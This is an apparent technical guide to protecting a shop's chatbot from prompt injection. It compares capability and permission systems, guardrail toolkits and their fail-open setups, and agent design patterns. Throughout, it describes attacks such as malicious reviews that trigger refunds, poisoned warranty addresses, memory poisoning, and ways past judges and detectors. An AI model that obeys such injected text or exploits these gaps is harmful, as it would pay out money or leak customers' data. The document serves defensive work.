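ToolFence gives each argument a rule about where its value may come from. A sensitive value must exactly match the user's request or a trusted record, or come from a named field in the output of a named tool during the current session. The model can choose other arguments freely. In the shop, a rule could require the recipient of a warranty e-mail to come from the "warranty contact" field of the shop's own product database. ToolFence would then reject an address from a review, however convincing it looked.

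As in Progent, a model writes the permissions before it reads any outside text, using only the user's request and tool schemas that the application's operator has reviewed. Ordinary code then checks each call's tool, its arguments, the stage of the task and how many uses remain. If a legitimate task needs a permission that the model left out, a second, isolated model reviews the request for it and may grant it.

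*AgentCap* relies on policies that people write in advance. Adapted from its banking example to the shop, a grant for warranty e-mails might look like this:

```
grant send_email {
    intent: [warranty_claim]
    requires: [look_up_order]
    budget: 1
    ttl: 30s
    bound_params: [recipient]
}
```

The permission allows one e-mail, expires after 30 seconds, and is available only if the chatbot already holds a valid permission to look up orders. The last line makes AgentCap reject a recipient that appears only in untrusted text. The model must declare an intent from the list, but AgentCap doesn't take this as evidence of good behaviour, since a hijacked model could declare anything.

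*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) focuses more on what earlier calls have used up. In its main example, an agent must send the public parts of a private report to Alice, once. The policy requires the text to come from the tool that removes private fields, and the recipient to match an address from a designated directory. The permission is `message.send(@target)`, where "target" stands for the address the directory returns. The user's permissions and a separate application limit must both have a send remaining. The checking code is in Lean, a programming language in which programmers can write machine-checked proofs about their programs.

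In Agenra, a failed send still uses up the permission. ToolFence returns the permission if it can confirm that nothing happened and holds it back if the outcome is unclear. Either rule would suit refunds better than an automatic retry, because a payment provider can pay a refund and then lose its connection before confirming it.

Checking where values came from would not by itself stop the refund that the review prompted, because the order number and the price both came from the shop's own database, as they should. A system would refuse that call because a question about descaling gives no permission for refunds. If the customer had been asking for a refund on that order, the permission would exist and the review could trigger the call early, perhaps before she had decided to send the kettle back.

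### What the tests found

The Progent, ToolFence and AgentCap trials all used AgentDojo, but with different models and attacks. Agenra's agent trials used the report task. The table gives the results without each system, then with it.

| System | Model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% to 1.0% | 73.6% to 59.6% | Extra model calls to write and update the policy |
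| ToolFence | Qwen3-max | 21.2% to 0% | 55.2% to 62.1% | 1.63 times as long per task |
| AgentCap | GPT-4o | 45.6% to 5.1% | 73.6% to 74.9% | Under 0.2 milliseconds per check |
| AgentCap | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% to 0% | 75.7% to 75.0% | Under 0.2 milliseconds per check |
| Agenra | Qwen | 15 of 20 to 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 in both cases | 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds for three to five calls, plus 22 to set up a task |

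Progent's task figures come from *AgentCap*, which reran Progent on the same 949 attacks. Shi and colleagues report that Progent kept the agent useful, while in the rerun its generated policies often blocked legitimate calls containing values the policies didn't cover. *AgentCap* presents a rival system, so its result deserves some caution, but the explanation is believable because a model that writes a policy in advance has to predict what the task will need.

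Shi and colleagues measured the 1.0% with Progent set to accept every proposed expansion, to simulate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing in that test, and the low figure depended on the policy-writing model proposing few harmful changes. The initial policy alone, without updates, cut successful attacks to 2.5%. A careful approver might improve the result, but approvals would take someone's time.

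Li and colleagues removed parts of ToolFence to find out what each contributed, using Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents. Without the rules about where arguments come from, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the reviewing model barely changed security, but task completion fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% for an agent with no defence.

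ToolFence did much worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark that spreads an attack over many records in a long task. With Qwen3-max, it reduced the attack success rate from 76.3% to 29.4%. An attacker can make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the task, and the reviewing model may then approve it. The shop's chatbot has shorter conversations and fewer tools, so it would probably be less exposed to such attacks.

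The attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o with AgentCap in place did so for simpler reasons. Some aimed only to change what the agent wrote to the user, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. In others, the policy didn't protect an argument or hadn't marked a field as untrusted. The people who wrote the policies had read the benchmark's task descriptions, although they finalized the policies before running the tests. A shop has no complete list of what its customers will ask, so its first policy would probably have more gaps. AgentCap reduced task completion more on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks, where GPT-4o's completion rate under attack fell from 74.1% to 62.2%.

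Agenra's trials are too small to establish much about attacks. A simpler guard the researchers wrote by hand also stopped all 20 attacks on Qwen. In separate trials with three configurations of Claude, no attack on the GitHub tasks succeeded even without a guard, so those trials couldn't measure any benefit.

Checking a rule is fast in all of these systems, and the delay comes from asking another model to write or review rules. On 200 AgentDojo cases, ToolFence raised the average time per task from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds, which a customer in a chat window would notice.

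### What the systems take on trust

Progent assumes that the user is honest, and ToolFence treats the user's request as a source of authority. These assumptions suit a personal assistant better than a shop's chatbot. If a dishonest customer asks for a £900 refund, the model may write a policy that allows it. The shop would still need its own checks on who owns the order and how much the customer paid.

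An honest user can also pass on an attacker's value. Li and colleagues tested ToolFence's permission rules on 285 unauthorised calls, and five got through. All five came from one task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord. The rule about origin allowed the number because it came from the user's request.

These systems also need accurate descriptions of their tools. In ToolFence, an outside company's description may mislead the model that proposes calls, but it can't create a permission, because the checking code uses its own reviewed copy. That copy must still be accurate. When Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues registered a tool as having fewer effects than it had, Agenra allowed an undeclared deletion.

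Every call must also pass through the checking code, and the agent must be unable to tamper with it. *AgentCap* assumes that an attacker can't forge its signed permissions or bypass its wrapper around the tools. Agenra's interface doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code running in the same process, so letting an agent run its own Python there would be unsafe. The shop could reduce this risk by running the refund gateway as a separate program with its own login.

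### Who writes the policy, and what happens when it is wrong

Developers can write the policy themselves, as they do for AgentCap and Agenra, or have a model write one for each task, as in Progent and ToolFence. Mellafe Zuvic would object to the second approach, since he wants no model output in a policy. As a compromise, Progent lets developers write fixed rules that apply to every task, and the model's rules can't permit anything the fixed rules forbid.

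A general-purpose assistant may need this arrangement because nobody can list all its tasks in advance. But the shop's chatbot has only four tools and perhaps a dozen common tasks. Its developers could write a short policy for each task and let the customer choose the task with a button, such as "get help with this order". Then they wouldn't need a model to write permissions, and they could test every policy before using it.

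Even specialists leave gaps in hand-written policies. Agenra's original policy for the report task let the agent send Alice any text marked as public, even if it had nothing to do with the report. The researchers added a rule that the text must come from the tool that removes private fields. An attacker could still have the agent run unrelated text through that tool and send the result, so they needed another rule restricting the tool's input.

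A policy can also block work that it should allow. AgentCap includes a program that examines a policy before anyone uses it. *AgentCap* reports a test on a customer-service policy with eight permissions, in which the permission to delete a customer was impossible to obtain because the rules required another permission first and also forbade holding the two together.

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues made 67 changes to policies to see what would go wrong. Of these, 22 stopped useful work, five allowed something forbidden and two did both. Customers would probably complain about blocked refunds, but the shop might not notice an excessive permission for months.

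Widening a permission can cause both problems at once. Suppose a customer may have one refund on her toaster and one on her kettle, and the gateway uses the first permission on its list that fits. A developer then widens the toaster's permission, which is first on the list, to cover either item. If the customer gets a refund on the kettle first, the gateway uses up the widened permission and then refuses to refund the toaster, because the remaining permission covers only the kettle. The same list would also allow two refunds on the kettle.

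Agenra can check whether a change like this breaks any sequence of calls that the old policy allowed. In a test of 51 changes, it approved all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. But a change can preserve every legitimate task and still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sends from one to two kept the report task working but also allowed a second send. Before changing its own policy, the shop should therefore test the new version on recorded calls, both for refunds that customers ought to get and for refunds that the gateway ought to refuse.

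## What rails can and cannot enforce

The shop's developers don't have to write every check themselves. Toolkits such as NeMo Guardrails come with dozens of ready-made rails, which developers switch on by adding a few lines to a configuration file. Rails that can stop a malformed call every time can look much the same there as rails that only make a bad call less likely.

### Five kinds of rail, and what decides

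NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* sorts rails by where they act. Input rails check the user's message before it reaches the model. Retrieval rails filter documents fetched from a knowledge base, and dialogue rails steer the conversation. Execution rails check tool calls, their arguments and their results. Output rails check the model's reply before the user reads it.

The table sorts typical rails by what makes the decision, because that matters more for security. It is based mostly on the catalogue in NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support*.

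| Kind of rail | Fixed code | Trained classifier | Another language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Search for forbidden patterns | Jailbreak classifier | Asked whether the message breaks company policy |
| Retrieval | Search for forbidden patterns | Detector of personal data | None built in |
| Dialogue | The steps of a developer's flow | None built in | Chooses which flow applies |
| Execution | Check of tool name and arguments | None built in | Asked whether a call is safe |
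| Output | Search for forbidden patterns | Detector of personal data | Asked whether the reply is acceptable |

Only fixed code can serve as a trust boundary. A developer can read a rule such as "a refund must not exceed the price paid" and work out exactly which calls it will allow. Nobody can do this for a classifier or a judge (a language model that reviews text for another one), because the verdict depends on wording that an attacker may have chosen. In the sample configuration in Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, the rail pastes the customer's message into a prompt and asks the judge whether to block it, so the customer can write instructions to the judge as well as to the chatbot.

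A rule written in code is a boundary only if it covers everything the policy depends on. One of Red Hat's demonstrations blocks any message that contains words such as "password", "secret" or "token". An attacker can avoid those words, while a customer who asks for help with a forgotten password is blocked. By contrast, when a pattern accepts only whole numbers as order numbers, the developers can tell in advance what it will let through.

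Classifiers and judges are still useful as added layers because they can handle questions that code can't. A judge can compare a reply about returns with the help page, or flag an abusive e-mail to a customer. When Rebedea and colleagues tested such a fact-checking rail in 2023, it was right about 80% of the time on a mixture of supported and unsupported answers. That is too unreliable to protect a payment key, but it would catch many wrong answers that the shop's other checks would not.

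### What the tool-calling rails check

NeMo Guardrails has two tool-calling rails, both of which are fixed code that runs without calling another model. As NVIDIA documented them in autumn 2026, one checks the calls that the model writes and the other checks the results that the application sends back.

Tool call validation checks that each call names a tool the application has declared and that its arguments fit that tool's schema. A tool declared without parameters must receive no arguments. If a schema is invalid, the rail blocks the request instead of skipping the check. For tools that the model's provider hosts, the rail checks only the type of tool, because the provider defines the arguments.

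Tool result validation checks that each result matches an earlier call in the conversation. The result must have the same identifier and tool name as the call, and it must be the only result for that call. Its content must be a string or a list of content blocks.

Both rails fail closed, so a violation, a parsing error or a malformed message stops the request. But they cover only part of what the shop needs. Of the three refund calls that reached the shop's gateway, they would block only `refund("my last order", "all of it")`. They don't check order records, so they would let through `refund(4418, 25)`, which is for the neighbour's lamp, and would also allow a £900 refund on a £30 kettle. They don't compare a call with what the customer asked for either, so they would let through the refund that the malicious review triggered.

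The rails also don't check the content of results. A review containing an instruction for chatbots to issue refunds is a well-formed string, so it would pass. The result rail doesn't yet enforce a schema either, so if a courier's system should return "delivered" but returns a paragraph of instructions, the rail would accept it.

The rails also do not verify where a call came from. The result rail checks only that the conversation is internally consistent, so a forged look-up and a forged result with the same identifier would pass. NVIDIA acknowledges this limit. The application can declare its tools or switch off either rail in the options for a single request, so the shop's server must set those options itself and never copy them from anything the browser sends.

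Streaming creates a smaller problem. The chatbot sends its reply as the model writes it, but the rail holds back the tool call until it has checked the whole call. A customer could therefore read that her refund is on its way just before the rail blocks it.

By the end of November 2026, NVIDIA had added checks for individual tools. Developers can require a call's arguments or a result's content to match a pattern or satisfy a short logical expression, or they can ask a judge whether the call is safe. The shop could use an expression to cap every refund at £200, but an expression that uses only the call's arguments can't compare the amount with what this customer paid for order 4417.

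A custom rail can do more. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Execution Guardrails for LLMs* describes one for version 0.21 of the toolkit. Each time the model emits a tool call, a flow runs Python validators before the tool executes. If the shop's validator looked up the order and the logged-in customer, it could make the same decision as the refund gateway. It would still be easier to bypass than the gateway, because it checks only calls that pass through the chatbot.

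### Hazards in the setup

NeMo Guardrails has two engines, LLMRails (the default) and IORails, and the choice between them determines which rails run. According to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, LLMRails is the full-featured engine and runs Colang's dialogue flows, while IORails is built for speed and handles input, output and tool rails.

On LLMRails, tool results bypass the input rails. NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library* warns that the toolkit treats these results as "trusted by default", but the shop needs its reviews treated as untrusted. In NVIDIA's demonstration, a tool that should return a client's identification number returns "BOMB ME" instead. The chatbot typically repeats those words to the user when only input rails are on, but refuses to answer when an output rail is added.

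NVIDIA therefore strongly recommends output rails, but they help less when a bad result leads to an action. If the shop's chatbot reads the malicious review and responds with a refund call and no text, an output rail that checks the wording of replies has no text to check.

NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* documents this gap in the add-on for LangChain agents. The add-on's rails check the text of a message but not the arguments of tool calls, so they would miss a social security number in the body of an outgoing e-mail. Some judges also flag tool calls that come without text, because they treat the empty message as a violation. As a workaround, NVIDIA suggests turning off the output rails and relying on input rails, but this removes the layer it recommends elsewhere against unsafe tool results. Rails that mask private details also don't work in this add-on, because the agent continues with the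 original text.

The tool-calling rails run only on IORails, which NVIDIA describes as opt-in and experimental. They support OpenAI's Chat Completions message format, but not yet those of Anthropic, Google's Gemini or Amazon's Bedrock. IORails also can't run dialogue or retrieval rails. If the shop adds a retrieval rail to a configuration that already has the two validation rails, the toolkit by default moves the whole configuration to LLMRails, where the validation rails stop running.

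A configuration mistake can do the same. If a developer misspells the name of a tool-calling rail, lists it twice or puts it in the wrong section, the toolkit falls back to LLMRails and runs without any of these rails. The setup therefore fails open when the configuration is bad, even though the rails themselves fail closed when a call is bad. The mistake is hard to notice because the chatbot still answers ordinary customers as before, and the only sign is a warning in the log.

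Developers can prevent the fallback with an option that stops the program from starting if IORails can't run the configuration. The newer checks for individual tools are safer because the program raises an error instead of dropping them. The same page uses new names for the configuration sections that hold the tool-calling rails. Developers who upgraded without changing the old names could also lose their rails, unless the new version still recognises those names.

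Bugs have also let content pass without a valid check. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24 list a fix for content-safety rails that treated unreadable answers from the judging model as passes. Another fix is for the server's message-checking endpoint, which could report a pass when the requested rails couldn't run on those messages. The shop should therefore test that its rails are running, for instance by sending a call to an undeclared tool through the live configuration after every change and confirming that the toolkit blocks it.

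### How many attacks a judge or detector misses

The NeMo Guardrails paper includes an early test of rails that use a language model to judge prompts and answers. Rebedea and colleagues took 100 harmful prompts, chosen from those that had been most successful at getting bad answers from a model, and 100 genuine requests for help. The input rail used a model to judge whether a prompt would make a chatbot break its rules. If the prompt passed, the chatbot answered it, and the output rail used a model to judge whether the answer was legal, ethical and harmless.

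| Model | Rails | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | None | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003 | Input | 87% | 3% |
| text-davinci-003 | Input and output | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | None | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Input and output | Close to 99% | 2% |

The weaker model gained far more from the rails. With gpt-3.5-turbo, they stopped about six more harmful prompts and turned away two honest ones.

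These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Both models are long out of date, and a sample of 100 is too small to distinguish a rail that misses 1% of attacks from one that misses 5%. The harmful prompts came from an existing collection, so nobody rewrote them after a refusal. They were all direct requests, with no instructions hidden in documents and no tool calls. Rebedea and colleagues also note that people disagree about which answers an output rail should allow, and they advise against using the toolkit alone, especially for safety.

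NVIDIA later tested how well several layers of safeguards detected violations of rules on content, topic and jailbreaks. Detection rose from 75% to 83% with the first layer and towards 99% with the rest. The first layer added about half a second to each reply, and the others added little. Output slowed from 112.9 to 98.7 tokens per second. The layers probably worked well together because they covered different rules. But NVIDIA was testing its own product on conversations it had selected, and a language model did much of the marking. The detection rate also doesn't measure how many honest requests the safeguards refused.

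Evidence on prompt injection detectors is more mixed. The filter that Alam and colleagues tested made no mistakes on 100 attacks and 50 innocent requests. With so few tests, it could still miss up to about 3% of similar attacks and block up to about 6% of innocent requests, at 95% confidence. Microsoft's classifier did not stop EchoLeak, and ToolFence's reviewing model had trouble with attacks spread over long tasks. The last two cases are more informative for the shop because the attackers were trying to defeat a particular system.

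False alarms are a bigger problem in a shop than in a balanced test. Suppose customers send 10,000 messages a day, ten of them attacks, and the input rail performs like the one with gpt-3.5-turbo. It would stop nearly all ten attacks but also block about 200 honest messages, so roughly 95% of the messages it blocked would be honest. The shop could flag suspicious messages for staff instead of refusing them, but flagging a message wouldn't stop the refund from going through.

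### A 99% rail and a hundred attempts

A rail that stops 99% of attacks may seem good enough until somebody attacks it repeatedly. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

An attacker would have an even chance of getting past the rail at least once in 69 attempts. If the rail really missed 5% of attacks, which the 2023 sample can't rule out, 14 attempts would be enough for an even chance.

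Attempts are rarely independent, so 63% can be too high or too low. The judges in the 2023 paper ran at a temperature of zero, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable answer each time. Sending them the same message a hundred times would usually produce the same verdict each time, so repetition would gain the attacker little, but a message that worked once would probably keep working. An attacker who changes the message after every refusal can improve with practice, in which case 63% is too low.

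Whether failures are independent also matters when an attack has to get past both a rail and the model. Suppose the rail misses 1% of attacks and the model falls for 1%. If the failures are independent, one attack in 10,000 gets past both, and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 1%. If every message that gets past the rail also fools the model, the model adds no protection and the chance is 63%, the same as with the rail alone. If the model reliably resists the attacks that the rail misses, the two together stop more attacks than they would if their failures were independent.

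The shop's choice of judge affects this. Red Hat notes that developers can use the chatbot's own model to check its input and output. This avoids running a second model, but a story about management approval that leads the model to issue a refund may also lead it to approve the message. A different model is less likely to have the same weaknesses, though models trained on similar text may still share some. Red Hat mentions separate judges mainly as a way to use smaller and faster models, and warns that small ones may be less accurate on complicated content.

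### Where each check belongs

Before the model runs, the shop's server can limit the length of a customer's message. Red Hat's documentation includes a custom rail that blocks messages over 100 words. A classifier can then look for injected instructions. It would be more useful on reviews than on customers' messages, because wrongly rejecting a review only leaves the chatbot with one fewer opinion of a product, while wrongly rejecting a message stops a customer from getting her refund. The shop could also check each review once, when someone posts it, so that no customer has to wait for the check.

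The tool-calling rail can reject the model's calls if they name an unknown tool or have badly formed arguments. This warns developers early that something is wrong and keeps obviously invalid calls from reaching the gateways. An output rail can compare text meant for the customer with the help pages and check it for other people's personal details.

The gateway at the tool should decide whether to pay a refund, and some rails can run there too. Red Hat can place NeMo Guardrails at an MCP gateway, which relays tool calls from many agents to the servers that run the tools, so developers don't have to add the same rails to every agent. Red Hat offers this only as a preview and doesn't recommend it for production.

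An e-mail needs both a code check and a judge at the tool. Code should decide who may receive it, since code can check whether the address belongs to this customer. A judge can then check the text for false promises or abuse, which code can't recognise. If the judge is unavailable, the shop should hold the e-mail, because nobody can recall it later. If the classifier that screens customers' messages is unavailable, the shop could reasonably let the chatbot continue, as long as the gateways still check every call.

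## Keeping untrusted text away from the choice of action

A gateway or a rail checks a tool call after the model has written it, and can miss the refund that a malicious review triggers. The shop's developers can also build the chatbot so that a review can't affect which calls the model makes.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be "impossible" for that input to trigger a consequential action, meaning one with negative side effects on the system or its environment. The agent's output also shouldn't cause harm later, for example through a link that sends private data to an attacker. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can give reliable guarantees, so they offer six design patterns for agents with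 narrower jobs.

The bluntest way to follow the principle is to take away the refund and e-mail tools when the model reads a review, as David C's advice on privileges would require. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proved that this prevents leaks under certain conditions. The proof compares an agent that may obey injected instructions with a reference agent that runs the same plan and never obeys them. If the system withdraws every tool that an injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read, and never restores them, injected instructions reveal nothing that the reference agent wouldn't also reveal. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single call, and that the attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages but not their exact timing.

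If the shop withdrew the e-mail tool one step too late, the model could send an e-mail before losing access. Even a fresh prompt can reintroduce an attacker's text. In SpAIware, a 2024 attack on ChatGPT, a web page caused the chatbot to save an instruction in its long-term memory, which then loaded into every later conversation.

The six patterns try to keep more of the chatbot useful than withdrawing its tools would.

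### Choosing the steps before reading

In the action-selector pattern, the model uses the customer's request to choose an action from a predefined list and never receives the result. The shop's code could show the customer her latest order or the kettle's reviews directly on the page. Because the model never receives the reviews, they can't influence it, but the chatbot also can't tell her whether reviewers found the kettle easy to descale.

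The plan-then-execute pattern lets the model read results only after it has committed to a list of calls. Suppose a customer asks the chatbot to e-mail her a summary of the kettle's reviews. The model plans two calls, one to read the kettle's page and one to send an e-mail to her address. If a review contains an instruction to issue a refund and the model tries to follow it, the dispatcher refuses the call because it isn't in the plan.

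However, the model writes the text of the e-mail after reading the reviews, so a malicious review can still change that text, and the customer may receive a link to a fake payment page from the shop's own address. The review could also change the recipient if the plan left the address open. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that has committed to using only the commands for finding and moving files. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. A plan is much safer if it fixes the arguments as well as the tools.

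The map-reduce pattern, named after a method for splitting a large computation among many computers, limits how much one document can affect the handling of the others. To summarize what reviews say about descaling a kettle, for example, a separate run of the model reads each review (the "map" step) and must answer "easy to descale", "hard to descale" or "not mentioned". Ordinary code then counts the answers (the "reduce" step). An injected instruction can at worst make the model misclassify the review that contains it, and a reviewer could do the same by lying about the kettle.

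A seller who posts fifty false reviews can still distort the count. Customers also lose any detail that doesn't fit the categories, such as a warning that the lid falls off. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a model propose categories before it reads the reviews. This would help with common complaints but probably not with unusual ones.

### A variable that the planning model never reads

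Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models. A planning model can call tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. They exchange information through named variables, which ordinary code manages. In the shop, the dispatcher could do this job when a customer asks for an e-mail about descaling:

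1. The planning model receives the customer's message and asks for the kettle's reviews.
2. The dispatcher fetches the reviews and stores them under the name REVIEWS. It tells the planning model only that REVIEWS now exists.
3. The planning model asks for a summary of what REVIEWS contains about descaling. The dispatcher puts the reviews into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as SUMMARY.
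4. The planning model writes a call to the e-mail tool, with the customer's address as the recipient and the name SUMMARY where the text should go.
5. The dispatcher replaces the name with the stored text and passes the completed call to the e-mail gateway.

If a review contains a demand for a refund, only the quarantined model reads it. That model may write a refund call in response, but the dispatcher treats all its output as text to store. The planning model never reads the demand, so the demand cannot prompt it to call the refund tool.

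The summary can still contain a malicious link, just as in the plan-then-execute pattern. Variables can also contain bad arguments. If a customer wants to contact the kettle's manufacturer, the planning model may use the quarantined model to find the warranty address and store it as ADDRESS. That value can come from the review with the false address. The planning model then sends the customer's details to ADDRESS without reading the address itself, so the e-mail gateway has to check it after the dispatcher has filled it in.

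In the code-then-execute pattern, the planning model writes the whole task as a program before anything untrusted arrives:

```
reviews = read_page("kettle")
summary = quarantined_model("What do these say about descaling?", reviews)
send_email(customer.address, "Descaling your kettle", summary)
```

A program can include loops and conditions, so it can handle more complicated tasks than a list of calls. Willison explains that CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, converts the user's request into a program in a Python-like language and checks the inputs and outputs of each step, so that data goes only to the right places. Without such checks, the program has the same weakness as the other designs, because a review can still alter the summary in the last line.

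### When the customer writes the attack

Planning before reading protects an honest customer from a malicious reviewer, but it doesn't protect the shop from a malicious customer, because the model plans from the customer's message. If she claims that management has approved a £900 refund, the model may include one in the plan, and only the gateway will stop it. The two-model split and map-reduce have the same limitation.

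The context-minimisation pattern partly solves this problem by deleting the customer's message before the model writes its reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a large discount. The model first turns her request into a database query for the latest offers. The application then removes her message from the prompt, and the model writes the quote from only the query results.

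Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, says he is slightly confused by this pattern. He takes it to work when the results can't include text from the original message. That condition is easy to break, as the paper's medical chatbot shows. A model summarises a patient's symptoms, and the application deletes the original message but keeps the summary, so an instruction that survives in the summary can still affect the final answer. The researchers suggest deleting the summary as well, or requiring it to follow a fixed form with no free text.

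An action selector gives similar protection if the application removes the customer's message before the model replies. These are the only two of the six patterns that limit what a customer's own prompt can do. Neither detects dishonest requests, so if "refund the latest order" is an allowed action, a customer whose order was fine can still ask for a refund. Removing the message also makes the reply less personal, because the model cannot refer to anything the customer wrote.

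### Three applications, redesigned

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten applications. Three of them are close to the shop's chatbot or to systems it might use.

| Application | Naive design | Revised design | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service chatbot | A classifier checks that the message is on topic, then the agent handles all of it | The model matches the message to a list of safe requests, and the application deletes the message before the reply | The chatbot refuses honest requests that nobody put on the list |
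| Booking assistant | One model reads the request, the calendar and the hotel descriptions, and can change any event or booking | The assistant plans from the request alone, and a model without tools rates each hotel | A hotel can still influence its own rating |
| SQL agent | One model reads query results, and writes and runs Python | The model writes the query and the analysis code without reading the data, and the code runs in a sandbox | A user can still extract data through the answers and charts |

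The researchers assume that the furniture shop's customer-service chatbot doesn't read product reviews, so they concentrate on the customer's prompt. An attacker might trick a customer into pasting in a prompt that makes the chatbot put her personal data into a web link. A customer might also get the chatbot to insult the company and then publish a screenshot. A topic classifier classifies the message as a whole, so an attacker can get past it by adding a question about sofas. The revised design instead runs the listed request that is most similar to the message, and refuses the message if no listed request is similar enough.

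The kettle shop's chatbot reads reviews, so it would also need the map-reduce design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend for a separate product recommender. They advise combining patterns anyway, because a single pattern is unlikely to cover every threat.

Both users and outside parties can attack the booking assistant. A user may slip a request for other customers' allergies into a restaurant booking, and a hotel may write in its description that the assistant should book the expensive suite. The revised assistant has only the user's own access to the calendar, so a curious user can't use it to see calendar data they couldn't already see. It also reads free time slots without event descriptions, since anyone who sends an invitation can write one. The shop could similarly return only the order fields the chatbot needs.

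The SQL agent loses the most functionality. In the naive version, the model runs a query, reads the result and tries again until it has a good answer. In the revised version, the model can't read the result, because anyone who can write to the database could have planted instructions in it. The model writes one query and the code to analyse the result, and can't check whether the answer makes sense.

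The paper contains arguments about these designs but no experiments, so it doesn't establish how much worse the revised versions would serve their users.

### Numbers and choices instead of text

Some tasks are impossible if the planning model learns nothing about what the quarantined model has read. An agent that fixes software bugs, for example, needs some information from the bug report, even though a stranger wrote it. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the quarantined model can send information to the planning model only as whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values, or choices from a list that the developers have vetted. None of these can contain an attacker's instruction.

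The quarantined model can send several such values at once, and the software enforces the format. The researchers also limit the length of any list of values so an attacker can't spell out a message in numbers. Free text can still go into a variable that the planning model never reads.

A short piece of free text would be less safe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could read external documentation as a strictly formatted description, with function names of at most 30 characters. Willison doubts that this would be safe and gives an example of a name an attacker might try, `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()`, which alludes to `rm -rf`, a command that deletes files.

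Jacob and colleagues built three agents with this design and compared them with undefended versions. The table gives the results without the defence, then with it.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% to 22.4% | 31.7% to 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% to 91.0% | 63.0% to 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% to 45.0% | 98.9% to 0% |

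The shopping agent had to find and buy products in a simulated online store. The attack was a review containing a false claim that the product was a banned substance and instructions for the agent to leave the page and buy something else. The defended agent never read the reviews. A quarantined model gave each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for how relevant it was. The agent received the median of each score and the number of reviews. One dishonest review barely changes a median, but a seller with enough fake accounts can still shift it.

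The calendar agent arranged meetings by e-mail, and the attacker replied with requests for the user's whole calendar. In the defended version, the quarantined model turned each reply into a choice of one-hour slots. This gave the planning model everything it needed to pick a time, which probably explains why the defence didn't make the agent worse at scheduling.

For the bug-fixing agent, the quarantined model read the report and returned the type of bug and the numbers of the suspicious files and lines. A second agent wrote three possible repair plans from this information. A judge that had read the report then chose a plan, but could return only the plan's number. The agent still fixed far fewer of the 180 bugs, and the researchers attribute this to the loss of the report's natural-language explanation.

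The zeros follow from the design, much as they did for Uppala's proxy, so the completion rates are more informative. The shopping result may make the design look better than it is, because the agent may not have needed much from the reviews. Its main job was to match a product to the features and price in the request, and the researchers had generated the reviews with GPT-4o because the store had none. The bug-fixing result is a better guide to tasks that depend on what somebody wrote.

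### When the answer is wrong on purpose

Suppose the shop wants to speed up refunds for damaged parcels. A customer pastes in an e-mail from the courier, and the quarantined model answers whether the courier confirmed the damage. If the answer is yes, the planning model calls the refund tool. A dishonest customer can write the e-mail herself, or add an instruction to it telling the model to answer yes. The model's answer has the right type and contains no instruction, but it still triggers the refund.

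Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent such deception, which they consider distinct from prompt injection. The distinction is reasonable for measuring a defence, but the shop loses £30 either way. Such deception also means that a yes-or-no answer can break the principle that untrusted input must not trigger a consequential action. Restricting the answer to one bit limits the attacker to outcomes that the developers have already planned for, so the developers should consider what would happen if each answer were false. A wrong answer about descaling is tolerable, but a refund should depend on a record that the customer can't write, such as the courier's delivery status, or be referred to a member of staff.

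One bit can also leak private data. Dongol analyses a plan in which the quarantined model reads a user's private notes together with an attacker's e-mail and gives an answer. The plan then sends the attacker a 1 or a 0, depending on that answer. Neither number is secret, but the e-mail can instruct the model to base its answer on the notes, so the attacker learns something about the notes from the number. An attacker who could repeat this with different questions would presumably learn more.

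The leak is worse when the answer is free text. In another of Dongol's examples, the quarantined model has the same notes and e-mail and drafts a reply to the attacker. It can quote the notes in the reply, which the planning model sends without reading. The shop can avoid both leaks by never giving the quarantined model a customer's order history and a stranger's review in the same prompt.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

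The position paper *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by NVIDIA researchers, objects that a fixed plan breaks easily. In its example, an agent has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service, but the service has moved to a new web address, so the planned call fails. A useful agent would read the updated documentation and change the call, but an agent with a fixed plan can only repeat the failed call. Debugging is even harder with a fixed plan, because each test result determines what the agent should try next.

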